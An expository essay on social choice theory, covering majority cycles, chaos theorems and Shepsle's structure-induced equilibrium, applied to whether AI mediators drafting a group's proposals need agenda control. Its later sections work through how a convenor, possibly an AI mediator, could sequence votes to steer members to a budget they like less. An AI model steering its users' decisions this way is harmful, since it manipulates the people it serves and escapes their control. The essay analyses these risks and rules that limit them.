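# Structure-induced equilibrium and agenda control by AI mediators

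## Why majority decisions can go round in circles

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Its oldest puzzle is that majority voting may never finish. If anyone can propose anything, and the group adopts whatever a majority prefers to the present decision, each decision can lose to another, and after a few votes the group can be back where it began. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle showed that rules about who may propose what can stop this. Political scientists call an outcome that stays put because of such rules a structure-induced equilibrium. Groups can now have an AI system draft and sort their proposals, which raises the question of whether the system needs power over what the group votes on in order for voting to settle.

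The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic example in 1785. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, sets it out with three voters and three options. Voter 1 ranks the options x, y, z from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them y, z, x, and voter 3 ranks them z, x, y. Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. This loop is called a majority cycle, and it arises even though each voter's ranking is consistent. An option that beats every other in a one-to-one majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. There isn't one here, because each option loses to another by two votes to one. Schwartz points out that larger groups can have cycles too, since any number of voters from three up, except four, can split into three minority factions with these same rankings.

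### Three voters and two issues

Condorcet's rankings look contrived, which raises the question of how often real preferences would produce such a cycle. Voting theorists usually study this with a spatial model, in which each issue is an axis and each possible decision is a point. Every voter has an ideal point, the outcome that voter likes best. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses the simplest version, in which a voter comparing two options prefers the one closer to their ideal point.

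Take a committee of three that must decide how many millions to spend on parks and how many on buses. Voter A wants to spend nothing, so A's ideal point is (0,0). B wants 4 for parks and 1 for buses, (4,1). C wants the reverse, (1,4). The distances from each ideal point to three possible budgets are these:

| Voter and ideal point | Distance to (1,1) | Distance to (2,2) | Distance to (0.8,2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
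| A (0,0) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.34 |
| B (4,1) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 3.42 |
| C (1,4) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.81 |

Suppose the status quo, the outcome that stands if no proposal passes, is (1,1). Someone proposes (2,2), which passes over A's objection because it is closer to what B and C each want (a distance of 2.24 against 3.00). Someone then proposes (0.8,2.2), which cuts the parks money and adds a little for buses. It passes over B's objection because A prefers it (2.34 against 2.83) and so does C (1.81 against 2.24). Finally, someone proposes returning to (1,1). A much prefers this and B slightly prefers it (3.00 against 3.42), so it passes over C's objection. After three votes, each won by a majority voting for what they preferred, the committee has the budget it started with.

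A different majority won each time: B with C, then A with C, then A with B. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, treats this as the source of most trouble with the idea of "the majority". When there is one question with two answers, there is a single majority, barring ties. With a second issue or a third answer, there are likely to be several overlapping majorities that want different things.

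The win set of x, written W(x), is the set of all options that a majority prefers to x. In the example, W(1,1) contains (2,2), W(2,2) contains (0.8,2.2), and W(0.8,2.2) contains (1,1). Under pure majority rule, where anyone may propose anything at any time and a proposal that beats the current outcome replaces it, an outcome is safe from replacement only if its win set is empty.

With a single issue there is normally such an outcome. If the committee had only parks to decide, the ideal points would be 0, 1 and 4, and C's figure of 1 would beat any other sum. A and C would vote down anything larger, and B and C would vote down anything smaller. Duncan Black proved in the mid-twentieth century that when options lie along one dimension and voters like them less the further they are from their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite is stable. This result can fail when there is a second dimension.

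Second dimensions are also hard to avoid. In *Redistribution Without a Median Voter*, Iversen and Goplerud (2018) consider three groups that must divide a fixed sum of money by majority vote, where each group cares only about its own share. Suppose two groups agree to split the money evenly and leave the third with nothing. The excluded group can offer one of them somewhat more than half and keep the rest. Both gain, and the group now left out can make the same kind of offer. No division of the money has an empty win set, because some majority can always gain by changing it. The policy has several dimensions because a division has several shares, even though no group holds opinions on several topics. Iversen and Goplerud conclude that virtually all economic policy is like this. A group discussing "the budget" is therefore usually discussing several dimensions, even if it thinks of the budget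 as one issue.

### Plott's condition and the chaos theorems

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a stable point exists under pure majority rule with more than one issue. If there is an odd number of voters and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal point, one voter's ideal point must sit exactly on the outcome. The other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Any move that attracts one member of a pair then repels the other, and the voter in the middle opposes every move, so no move can win a majority.

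Feld and colleagues put the same condition in terms of median lines. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it, and a point is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. In the committee, the line through A and B is a median line, since it has only C on one side and nobody on the other. The same is true of the line through A and C and the line through B and C. These three lines form a triangle, so no point lies on all of them. If a budget is off the line through A and B, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both A and B, so those two will vote for the change. The same argument works for the other two lines. Every possible budget is off at least one of the three lines, so every budget loses to some other budget.

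An equilibrium exists only if the three ideal points lie on a line. If C's ideal point moves to (2,0.5), exactly halfway between A and B, it becomes unbeatable. If it then moves to (2,0.6), there is no longer a stable point. This is what theorists mean when they write that an equilibrium "almost never" exists, since a small change to a single ideal point generally destroys it. Having many voters does not by itself help. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to a continuous spread of voters and found that it requires the same symmetry. For any range of directions away from the point, as many voters must want to move that way as want to move the opposite way.

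When a group has no stable point, its majority decisions can cycle well beyond a small region of similar compromises. Richard McKelvey showed this in 1976 for distance preferences. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) then proved it under much weaker assumptions, assuming only that voters have continuous preferences and that no two of them have identical preferences, even locally. In general, virtually all points then belong to the same cycle, so a chain of majority votes leads from almost any outcome to almost any other. Norman Schofield and Linda Cohen published related theorems in 1978 and 1979, and the results became known as the chaos theorems.

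A chain of majority votes can take the committee from one budget to another that every member likes less. In the committee, (2,2) loses to (0.8,2.2), which loses to (1,1). Then (1,1) loses to (3.9,3.9), because B and C are each 2.90 from that budget and 3.00 from (1,1). Yet all three voters prefer (2,2) to (3.9,3.9). Economists call such an outcome Pareto dominated, and McKelvey pointed out that a suitable sequence of votes can generally reach even these outcomes.

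### From possible paths to actual ones

The name "chaos theorem" has misled some readers. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* says that readers, including academics, misread the theorem as predicting that majority rule will scatter policy at random. Schwartz thinks people have over-interpreted the spatial results in general. McKelvey proved that a path exists. His proof doesn't address whether anyone will propose the steps along it, in what order, or whether the group will stay to the end.

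Many conditions must hold for a real committee to follow such a path to a bad outcome, as the last vote shows. Moving from (1,1) to (3.9,3.9) nearly quadruples both spending lines, yet B and C vote for it for a gain of 0.1. Feld and colleagues point out that the idea that a group can end up anywhere assumes that voters act on differences so slight that they are almost indifferent, that they vote for whatever they like better at each step without looking ahead, and that somebody knows everyone's preferences well enough to find the next proposal. The theorem also sets no limit on the number of steps, which Feld and colleagues found matters a good deal. They also found that majority rule tends to pull decisions towards the middle of the voters' ideal points. Moving from any starting point to one nearer the middle takes at most two votes, while moving further out can take an impractically long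 agenda, or one that swings wildly back and forth across the space.

Early experiments pointed in the same direction. In a laboratory study published in 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had committees decide by majority rule with nothing to prevent cycling. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that the chaos result did not appear to describe how those committees behaved. Their explanation is that equilibrium and disequilibrium are properties of models, and that showing a model describes a committee takes separate evidence. That seems right, and it applies to both sides of the argument about mediators. A proof that cycles are possible is weak evidence that a given deliberation will have one, and how often cycles occur in practice is an empirical question.

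Fiorina and Shepsle also describe the opposite case, where a stable outcome exists but the group never reaches it. Four voters choose among five options, and an option needs three votes to replace another. Four of the options form a cycle. The fifth neither beats nor loses to any of them, so a group that starts in the cycle stays there. Someone who wants a deliberation to end well therefore has to care both whether an outcome can be beaten and whether it can beat the alternatives.

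The theorems also have a more constructive reading. Groups do reach decisions that last, and majority rule alone rarely accounts for this, so something else must help explain it, and procedure is the obvious candidate. For Fiorina and Shepsle, the main lesson is that "other features" of democratic institutions are decisive.

### Rules and discretion

An AI mediator is an AI system that drafts, selects, orders or summarises options for a group making a decision. It need not have a vote. The three committee members might each tell it what they care about, then vote on a few budgets it drafts. A city might use it to condense thousands of comments into a page of choices. People do all the voting in both cases, but the system does work once done by a chair, a clerk or a drafting committee, and some of that work determines which options they vote on.

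The agenda, in the broad sense used here, covers which options the group votes on, in what order, in what bundles, and when voting ends. The group can settle each of these in advance with rules that bind whoever runs the process, and such rules make up the agenda structure. The mediator has discretion over whatever the rules don't determine. An actor with discretion over all or most of the agenda has agenda control.

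If the committee's members agree beforehand that each motion may change the parks figure or the buses figure but not both, nobody can move the group from (1,1) to (2,2) in one vote, whoever the chair is and whatever the chair wants. Suppose instead that there is no such rule, and the mediator has all three budgets and decides which to put forward next and when to stop. If voting starts at (1,1) and follows the cycle, stopping after one vote gives (2,2) and stopping after two gives (0.8,2.2). Both arrangements limit what the members can do, but only the second makes the result depend on the mediator's judgement, or on its preferences if it has any, since a sole agenda setter can use a cycle to steer the result.

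A practical test for discretion is to imagine replacing the mediator with another that obeys all the same rules. If the options that reach a vote could change, the mediator had discretion. The test also reveals discretion in rules that look like pure structure. Under the rule "Amendments must stick to the subject", for example, somebody has to decide what the subject is, and two honest mediators could decide differently. Nearly all real procedures mix structure and discretion, so the important question is how much the rules leave open and to whom.

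### The coherence argument

The case for giving an AI mediator agenda control starts from Plott's condition. Most decisions worth deliberating about involve several issues, so there will almost never be an option that survives every possible challenge. Groups still reach decisions because most possible challenges never come to a vote. In an ordinary committee, this is partly because writing a serious counter-proposal takes somebody an evening. A mediator that writes a competent new draft in seconds for anyone who asks removes this obstacle to new challenges.

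Three failures then become more likely. The group may cycle, as A, B and C did. It may keep revising without end, even if it never returns to an earlier draft, because some majority would always welcome another change. Or it may vote on one issue at a time and end up with a package (a set of decisions on several issues, adopted together) whose parts do not fit, such as a new bus depot and no money for buses.

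A defender of the argument can grant that fixed rules help with all of this, but people write rules before they have seen the proposals. During the deliberation someone has to judge whether two drafts are really the same, whether an amendment belongs to the question at hand, which decisions only make sense together, and when further changes are no longer worth the time. Putting each of those judgements to a vote wouldn't solve the problem, because votes about the agenda can cycle too. People will also dispute the rules themselves, because, as Fiorina and Shepsle observe, those who lose under one set of arrangements have an incentive to press for different ones. On this argument, one actor with a view of the whole therefore has to make the agenda choices. The AI mediator has every contribution in front of it and can apply the same standard to the thousandth proposal as to the first. The argument's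 conclusion is that the mediator needs discretion over all or most of the agenda if the deliberation is to stay coherent.

The premise about several issues is sound, and so is the claim that proposals must be limited somehow. The step from limits to discretion needs testing. Needing limits does not by itself mean that a group needs someone with discretion over which proposals it considers, and Shepsle's result is about the limits. The argument succeeds only if fixed rules do too little to prevent cycling, endless revision or incoherent packages, and only control of most of the agenda would make up the shortfall. Showing that a mediator needs discretion over one small matter, such as merging duplicate drafts, would not establish the conclusion.

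## How Shepsle's rules make an outcome stable

Most legislatures restrict what members can propose and when. A transport committee, for example, typically handles transport bills and decides which of them to send on, and the full chamber can then change those bills only in certain ways. Shepsle built such restrictions into a model in 1979. In the model, a committee system divides the work among smaller groups of members, a jurisdictional arrangement gives each group its own subject, such as parks or buses, and an amendment control rule determines how far the whole body may alter what a committee sends it. The terms come from legislatures, but Shepsle meant the model to apply to many kinds of organisations.

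Amendment control can be strict or loose. Under a closed rule, members can only accept or reject the committee's proposal. Under a germaneness rule, they can amend it, but only on the issue it already covers. With no control, they can turn a parks bill into a new budget, which restores most of the freedom of pure majority rule.

Shepsle showed that rules like these can keep an outcome in place even when a majority prefers something else. The chaos theorems assume that any option a majority prefers to the current one can come to a vote, and Shepsle dropped that assumption. The stable outcome still depends on the members' preferences, and it generally moves if their ideal points do.

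### Who may propose what

In 1981 Shepsle and the political scientist Barry Weingast gave a general definition, which covers a single convenor with an exclusive right to propose as easily as a rule that binds everyone equally. Let x be the status quo, and let s be a coalition, meaning any set of members who act together (one member on their own also counts). The definition uses these sets:

- g_s(x) is everything the rules allow s to propose while x is the status quo.
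- P_s(x) is the part of g_s(x) that every member of s prefers to x. These are the proposals that s is both able and willing to make.
- W(x) is the win set from before, which contains everything a majority prefers to x.

An outcome x* is a structure-induced equilibrium if W(x*) ∩ P_s(x*) = ∅ for every coalition s. This means that no proposal a coalition both can and wants to make would defeat x*.

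Under pure majority rule, usually no outcome passes this test. With no limits on proposals, g_s(x) contains every option for every coalition s. Suppose that some option y beats x. The members who prefer y to x form a coalition s that is free to propose y. So y is in both W(x) and P_s(x), and x is not an equilibrium. An outcome therefore passes only if its win set is empty, which Plott's condition shows is rare when there is more than one issue.

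A rule that restricts proposals makes g_s(x) smaller, so P_s(x) can shrink but not grow, while W(x) does not change. A majority can therefore prefer another outcome to a structure-induced equilibrium, and usually one does, but its members cannot get that alternative to a vote.

### One issue at a time

Suppose the three members from the earlier example adopt a germaneness rule, so that a motion may change the parks figure or the buses figure but not both. Anyone may still make a motion, and nobody has special powers. On parks the members want 0, 4 and 1, so the median (the middle figure) is 1. On buses they want 0, 1 and 4, and the median is again 1. Taking the median on each issue gives (1,1), which lost to (2,2) under pure majority rule. This is how the members would vote on some changes to it:

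| Motion at (1,1) | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise parks to 2 | against | for | against | fails |
| Cut parks to 0 | for | against | against | fails |
| Raise buses to 2 | against | against | for | fails |
| Cut buses to 0 | for | against | against | fails |
| Raise both to 2 | against | for | for | would pass, but the rule forbids it |

The size of the change makes no difference. A and C oppose any increase in parks, and B and C oppose any cut. On buses, A and B oppose any increase, and B and C oppose any cut. B and C still prefer (2,2), but they can't reach it in two permitted steps either, because the first step fails. Raising parks alone gives (2,1), which is 3.16 from C's ideal point, while the current budget is only 3.00 away. B opposes raising buses alone for the same reason.

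The rule also draws the members to (1,1) from elsewhere. Fiorina and Shepsle, whose earlier example had a stable option that the group never reached, compare an equilibrium that both attracts and holds to a black hole, and doubt that social science has many. The equilibrium at (1,1) comes fairly close. When members judge a single figure by its distance from the one they want, a majority always sides with the median voter. C is the median voter on parks, so every parks motion that passes must bring the figure closer to 1. The same is true of buses, with B as the median voter. Votes that always move a figure closer to the same target cannot cycle. They could still go on closing the gap in ever smaller steps, and preventing that requires a different kind of rule.

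The order in which members take up the issues doesn't change the outcome. If the budget starts at (3,3), the members can cut parks to 1 and then buses to 1, or cut buses first. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, describe this as a general property of deciding one dimension at a time, whatever the starting point. A different chair who chose a different order would therefore end up with the same budget, provided that members can keep making motions until none passes. By the test of swapping one mediator for another, the chair has no discretion over the result.

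The coherence argument has a serious problem, because a one-sentence rule prevents the cycle without giving anyone control of the agenda. The members can write this rule before anyone makes a proposal.

Voting one issue at a time has a drawback, which Feld and Grofman describe. It will find a Condorcet winner if there is one. If there isn't, the group gets an outcome that it can defend on each issue separately, and probably nobody will notice that it loses to other options that change several issues at once. That may be true of a faculty meeting, but it seems less likely with an AI mediator that will draft (2,2) for anyone who asks. B and C would then have to accept the rule knowing exactly what they were giving up.

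### What committees add

The germaneness rule leaves everyone free to propose changes on either issue. Shepsle's model also limits who may propose them. Suppose B is now a one-person parks committee and C a one-person buses committee, and only the committee for an issue may propose changes to its figure. A parks figure of 3 is then stable. A and C would vote down the increase B wants. They would prefer a lower figure, but only B may propose one, and B doesn't want to.

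The same reasoning applies to any parks figure and any buses figure from 1 to 4, so the members could stay at (1,1), (2,2) or even (4,4). All three would rather have (2.5,2.5) than (4,4), but B will not give up parks money while buses stay at 4, and C will not give up buses money while parks stay at 4. Each could propose a cut only to their own favourite item, and the rule doesn't let them offer the two cuts together.

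Once the group reaches one of these equilibria it stays there, but the rules don't move it toward one, so much depends on the starting budget. B also has discretion, since no rule determines when B reopens the parks question. Shepsle's full model thus gives some people agenda power but divides it by subject, so neither B nor C controls the agenda for the whole budget. Under the simpler germaneness rule, an outcome can be stable without anyone having even this limited power.

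### Two rules for local projects

Shepsle and Weingast took two of their examples from the pork barrel, an American term for public spending on projects that each benefit one district at everyone's expense. In one, a bill containing every district's project comes to a vote with no amendments allowed. In the other, members may strike one project from the bill, add one, or substitute one for another.

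An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Five districts each have a project that costs 5 million and is worth 6 million to that district alone. The districts split the cost of every funded project equally, so each pays 1 million per project. If the bill funds k projects, a district whose project is funded gains 6 − k million, and a district whose project is not funded loses k million.

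Under pure majority rule these bills cycle:

1. The bill with all five projects gives every district a gain of 1. It loses to a bill for districts 1, 2 and 3 alone, which gives each of those three a gain of 3.
2. That bill loses to one for districts 1 and 4. District 1 now gains 4, district 4 goes from a loss of 3 to a gain of 4, and district 5 loses only 2 where it had been losing 3.
3. Districts 2, 3 and 5 then vote to fund nothing, since each of them is losing 2.
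4. Funding nothing loses unanimously to the bill with all five projects.

A closed rule stops this if the only choice is between all five projects and none. The full bill passes by five votes to none, and nobody would rather go back to funding nothing. But the rule must also determine what goes into the bill, as well as forbid amendments. If a drafter could choose the projects, a closed bill for districts 1, 2 and 3 would also beat funding nothing, by three votes to two. Requiring the bill to include every project that a district submits would remove the drafter's choice, without anyone having to judge which projects belong together.

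Allowing changes to one project at a time also produces an equilibrium, but a much worse one. Striking district 1's project saves each of the other districts 1 million, so the motion passes by four votes to one. The remaining projects are then struck in the same way until the bill is empty. A motion to add a project back fails, because it helps one district and costs the other four money. Swapping one project for another doesn't win a majority either, since one district gains, one loses and three are indifferent. The only stable outcome is to fund nothing, though every member would prefer the full bill.

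Real members might not let this happen. The prediction assumes that members treat each vote as if it were the last. A member who looked ahead would see that anyone who votes to strike district 1's project would probably lose their own project next, and might refuse to begin. Still, the example shows that stability isn't a sufficient goal, because a group can choose a rule that ends cycling and regret the outcome. The group could fix this by giving a mediator discretion or by choosing a different rule.

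### Who decides what counts as one issue

The germaneness rule assumes that the issues are already agreed. The members could debate the total budget first and then how to split it, even though parks and buses look like natural categories. The totals they want are 0, 5 and 5, so the median is 5. On the split, measured as parks money minus buses money, they want 0, 3 and −3, so the median is 0. The outcome is a budget of 5 million split evenly, or (2.5, 2.5). With the same preferences and the same kind of rule, the three members now spend 5 million instead of 2 million.

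Feld and Grofman use academic hiring as an example. A department could first decide how senior the new colleague should be, and then whether to look for a theorist or an empirical researcher. It could instead decide first on political ideology, and then on whether the person should work on big questions or small ones. If these are different ways of describing the same candidates, each pair of questions leads to a definite choice, but the two choices can differ. They suspect that this explains some of the procedural haggling at faculty meetings, which might otherwise look irrational.

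They also prove a limit on how far the choice of issues can move the result. The limit depends on the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. With two issues at right angles to each other, such as parks and buses or the total and the split, the outcome must lie within √2 times the yolk's radius of the yolk's centre. For m issues the limit is √m times the radius. In the three-member example the yolk has its centre at about (1.65,1.65) and a radius of about 1.20, so no way of defining the two issues can take the budget more than about 1.70 from that centre. Each member's ideal point is further away than that, so no member can get exactly the budget they want by defining the issues.

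The yolk tends to shrink as the number of voters grows, if their ideal points are spread fairly symmetrically. Feld and Grofman therefore expect the definition of issues to matter most in small groups. How an AI mediator sorts comments into topics would then matter more with seven people than with seven thousand, at least where members vote on each topic separately and their views are not too lopsided.

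In practice, legislatures have had to decide who draws these lines. In the U.S. House of Representatives, a member can object that an amendment isn't germane, the chair rules on the objection, and members can overturn the ruling on appeal. The chair has to exercise judgement, but only about one amendment at a time and under a body of precedent.

The House rule also has a large gap. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, a guide to the chamber's procedures, germaneness limits amendments but not the contents of the original bill, which may cover several subjects. In the three-member group, whoever writes the first draft could then offer (2,2) as a single bill. If the others may not amend it, it beats (1,1). If they may amend one figure at a time, A and C cut parks to 1, A and B cut buses to 1, and the draft then matches the status quo. An AI mediator that writes opening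 drafts therefore has much more influence when amendments are closed than when they are open, even if it follows the germaneness rule.

### When members trade votes

The calculation of (1,1) also assumes separable preferences, meaning that what a member wants on one issue doesn't depend on the decision about the other. This is why the group could vote on parks and buses in either order. A member who wants buses only if there is a new park for them to serve has no fixed preferred figure for buses, so the median on buses may shift after the parks vote.

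Even with separable preferences, members can link issues by trading votes. B cares a lot about parks and C about buses. We can measure a member's gain from a deal as the reduction in squared distance from that member's ideal point. Squared distance ranks budgets in the same order as distance does, and we can add the gains on the two issues.

| Change from (1,1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks to 2 | −3 | +5 | −1 |
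| Buses to 2 | −3 | −1 | +5 |
| Both | −6 | +4 | +4 |

Each change fails by two votes to one if members simply vote for what they want. But B can offer to support buses if C supports parks. Both motions then pass, and the group reaches (2,2) without breaking the germaneness rule, which stops B and C from combining the two changes in one proposal but not from trading votes.

The deal needs enforcement. Once the parks increase has passed, B is better off voting against the buses increase and keeping the gain. Even if both increases pass, A can propose cutting parks back to 1, and C is tempted to agree. If motions may continue indefinitely, the trade lasts only as long as B and C both keep resisting such offers. The trade is much easier for them to sustain if voting ends after the second motion.

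*Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017) describes a proof that, under certain conditions, groups do not need to restrict vote trading to prevent cycling. William Riker and Steven Brams had suggested in 1973 that they might need to, because each deal gives the losers a reason to offer a new one, which could bring cycling back. The model has an odd number of voters, a fixed list of yes-or-no proposals and separable preferences. Voters exchange votes as if they were physical ballots, so nobody can go back on a deal. Two voters trade whenever an exchange would immediately make both better off, and they exchange no more votes than they need to. Such trading always stops after a finite number of steps, regardless of how many voters or proposals there are or which available trade comes first.

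If the group votes yes or no on raising parks to 2, and separately on raising buses to 2, the trade between B and C is the only one that happens. Afterwards B holds two of the three parks votes and C holds two of the three buses votes. A has one vote on each, and can't offer B or C anything worth giving up their majority for. Trading stops at (2,2), whereas voting without trades would have left the group at (1,1). The theorem therefore guarantees that trading ends, but not that it ends at the outcome the germaneness rule would have produced without trades.

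Casella and Palfrey then tested the model in a laboratory, with five-person committees deciding two or three proposals. Under each of the three sets of preferences they used, at least two-thirds of the final vote allocations were stable, meaning that no pair could gain from another trade. Although 96% of groups made at least one trade, final outcomes often matched what the group would have decided without trading. Many trades gave people more votes on the issues they cared about most without changing which proposals passed. Casella and Palfrey suggest that people made these trades out of caution.

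The experiment suggests that trading is less of a threat than the theory alone implies. But it used short, fixed lists of proposals, and the convergence proof doesn't cover deliberations in which people can keep suggesting new figures. A group that wants the proof to apply would need to close its list before trading begins, which is another restriction members can adopt in advance.

It is also not obvious that a group should want to prevent vote trading. Casella and Palfrey quote the political scientist Arthur Bentley, who argued in 1908 that trading votes is how legislatures adjust competing interests. In the example, B and C together gain 8 and A loses 6. Someone who thinks strong preferences should count for more than weak ones might welcome the deal, although A would have reason to object.

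### How far the result reaches

Shepsle's result does not guarantee that every sensible-looking set of rules has an equilibrium. In *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981*, Weingast recalls that when he and Shepsle were writing their early papers, it was unclear whether structure-induced equilibria existed. He considers the question settled since. But in 1992 the political scientist Douglas Dion examined Shepsle's existence result, called it "extremely fragile", and offered repaired models.

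These judgements can be reconciled, because equilibria exist under some rules, as the three-member example shows, and small changes to the rules can remove them. Suppose the members keep the germaneness rule but decide that parks and buses both belong to the subject of "public amenities". A motion may then change both figures, so the move from (1,1) to (2,2) is now allowed, as is every other step in the original cycle. The wording of the rule is the same as before, but it no longer prevents anything. The earlier version worked because each subject contained only one number.

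Some decisions can't be divided up in this way. In the case that Iversen and Goplerud describe, three groups share out a fixed sum, so changing one group's share always changes at least one other. A rule could allow only transfers between two groups at a time. Each transfer would then have one supporter and one opponent, with the third group indifferent, so none would win a majority. The rule would end the cycling by keeping whatever division came first, because every division would be stable, even one that gave everything to a single group.

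Bringing back a chair can restore equilibrium in a subject with several dimensions. Fain, in *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*, models committees whose chairs can require the final outcome to lie on a line they choose through the status quo. Structure-induced equilibria always exist under this arrangement, because the line reduces the decision to one dimension. Starting from (1,1), a chair who chose the line on which parks and buses rise together would get (2.5,2.5), while one who chose the line on which only parks can change would get (1,1) again. This is probably the best support in structure-induced equilibrium theory for giving an AI mediator discretion, since somebody may need to pick a line when the subjects are too broad. But any fixed choice of line would also produce an equilibrium, so the case for discretion would have to be that the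 mediator might choose a better one.

The model also assumes that the rules will last and that everyone will obey them, as Shepsle (2016) acknowledges in *The Rules of the Game*. He also acknowledges that his earlier approach explained little about where rules come from. Self-governing groups can change, suspend or ignore their rules. The House can set aside its standing rules for a particular bill if two-thirds of those voting agree, and a simple majority can adopt a special procedure that its Committee on Rules proposes.

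Shepsle also imagines how a simple majority could get around the Senate's rules. Those rules carry over from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a change to them takes two-thirds of the senators voting. On the first day of a new Congress, the majority leader announces that the Senate is a new body and must therefore adopt its rules afresh. The minority objects that this breaks the existing rules. A simple majority sets the objection aside and then adopts new rules without the two-thirds vote.

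An AI mediator might make such rules harder to break by accident, since software can refuse to put a forbidden motion to a vote, but it can't make a group want to keep them. B and C both prefer (2,2) to (1,1), and they are a majority. If two votes are enough to suspend the germaneness rule, they can suspend it and move the budget to (2,2). B has reason to hesitate, though, because without the rule A and C can then move the budget from (2,2) to (0.8,2.2), which B likes less than the (1,1) that the rule kept in place.

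## What a sole agenda setter can do with a cycle

Suppose B and C suspend the germaneness rule, and the group appoints a convenor who alone may make proposals and who decides when voting ends. Every proposal still needs two of the three members' votes. The convenor has no vote but has the same ideal point as A, a budget of (0,0). An AI mediator in this position might have no preferences, in which case its "ideal point" would be whichever budget its drafts tend towards.

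Shepsle and Weingast took this case from McKelvey, and their definition of structure-induced equilibrium covers it. The budget (0,0) is stable because B and C would prefer many other budgets but aren't allowed to propose them, while the convenor is allowed to but doesn't want to.

(0,0) is also the only stable budget. As before, any budget off the median line through A and B loses to one that A and B both prefer, and the convenor, who agrees with A, will propose it. The same is true of any budget off the line through A and C. The two lines meet only at (0,0), so from any other budget the convenor can propose one that it prefers and that will pass.

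### Three votes to an empty budget

If the convenor proposes (0,0) straight away, B and C vote it down, because (1,1) is 3.00 from each of their ideal points and (0,0) is 4.12. A less direct route succeeds:

| Proposal | Votes for, with change in distance | Vote against |
|---|---|---|
| From (1,1) to (2,2) | B (3.00 to 2.24), C (3.00 to 2.24) | A |
| From (2,2) to (0,2.5) | A (2.83 to 2.50), C (2.24 to 1.80) | B |
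| From (0,2.5) to (0,0) | A (2.50 to 0), B (4.27 to 4.12) | C |

The convenor first raises spending, the opposite of what it wants, and ends the voting at (0,0). B and C each vote yes twice and finish worse off than they started.

The budget of (0,0) under the convenor is as stable as (1,1) was under the germaneness rule, since both pass the same test. But (1,1) came from the members' median preferences and would have been the same under any chair. If the members replace this convenor with one who shares B's ideal point, the only stable budget becomes (4,1). Stability therefore can't be the reason to give a mediator discretion, because a mediator with any of these aims would produce a stable budget.

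### Voting on the status quo last

The members can limit the convenor a good deal with a simple rule that the winner of the earlier votes must beat the original status quo, (1,1), in a final vote. The three-step route then fails at that vote, because B and C both prefer (1,1) to (0,0).

The convenor needs A and one other member to win the final vote. B will accept any budget less than 3.00 from (4,1). A's and B's ideal points are 4.12 apart, so with B's support the convenor can get no closer to (0,0) than about 4.12 − 3.00 = 1.12, at roughly (1.09,0.27). No sequence of earlier votes can improve on that. The convenor could instead make the mirror-image deal with C and get (0.27,1.09), so it can still choose whether most of the cut falls on buses or on parks.

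*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses a final choice between one proposal and the status quo. In its model, an official who wants the largest possible budget makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. How much the official gets depends on what happens if the voters refuse.

Suppose the three members are deciding only on parks, where C's figure of 1 is the median. If refusal means no money for parks, C will accept anything up to 2, and so will B, who wants 4, so the official gets 2. If refusal means 0.5, C will accept no more than 1.5. If it means 1 or more, the official can't get any increase. A lower fallback leads to higher spending because it makes refusal worse for C.

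Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and the official cannot change it. In Oregon at the time, school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a statutory amount, which started from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. The formula could therefore strengthen or weaken a board's position decades later. The equivalent danger with an AI mediator is letting it decide, or describe in its own terms, what happens if the group rejects its draft. A final yes-or-no vote offers the members little protection if the alternative is having no budget.

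The rule also works only once. If the convenor can start another round after the final vote, the budget that just passed becomes the new status quo. The convenor can then make a deal with C, then one with B, and so on. If it takes the best available budget each time, the successive budgets are about 1.12, 0.39, 0.17 and 0.08 from (0,0). The rule keeps working only if (1,1) remains the point of comparison until the members themselves choose to reopen the question.

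The power to act last matters in ordinary legislatures too. A committee in the U.S. Congress can hold a bill back or write its first version, but once the bill reaches the floor, a majority can change it into something the committee dislikes. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) argue that committees still have so much influence largely because their members get a second chance at the bill in conference, where the House and Senate settle the differences between their versions. Other members who expect this have reason to strike a deal with the committee beforehand. A mediator that writes the first draft and leaves members free to amend it is therefore weaker than one that also prepares the final text and can withdraw it.

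In Fain's model, a chair who picks the line can effectively veto anything worse for the chair than the status quo, but has limited power to make the committee approve a particular point.

### Voters who look ahead

The route to (0,0) depends on B and C treating each vote as if it were the last, and they might learn not to. *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (Eckel and Holt, 1989) reports on laboratory committees that voted under a fixed agenda. People began by voting for whatever they preferred at each step and became more strategic with experience. Holding several meetings with the same preferences encouraged strategic voting more than publishing how many voters held each preference. A group that meets a mediator once may therefore be easier to steer than a standing committee.

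How much foresight helps depends on the procedure. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, Shepsle and Weingast (1981) studied majority voting when everyone acts strategically. Their result, published in final form in 1984, uses a relation called covering. An option x covers y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y. Suppose the setter must announce a list of proposals in advance, and each proposal then faces whichever option is currently winning. If the voters look ahead, the setter cannot get any outcome that the status quo covers.

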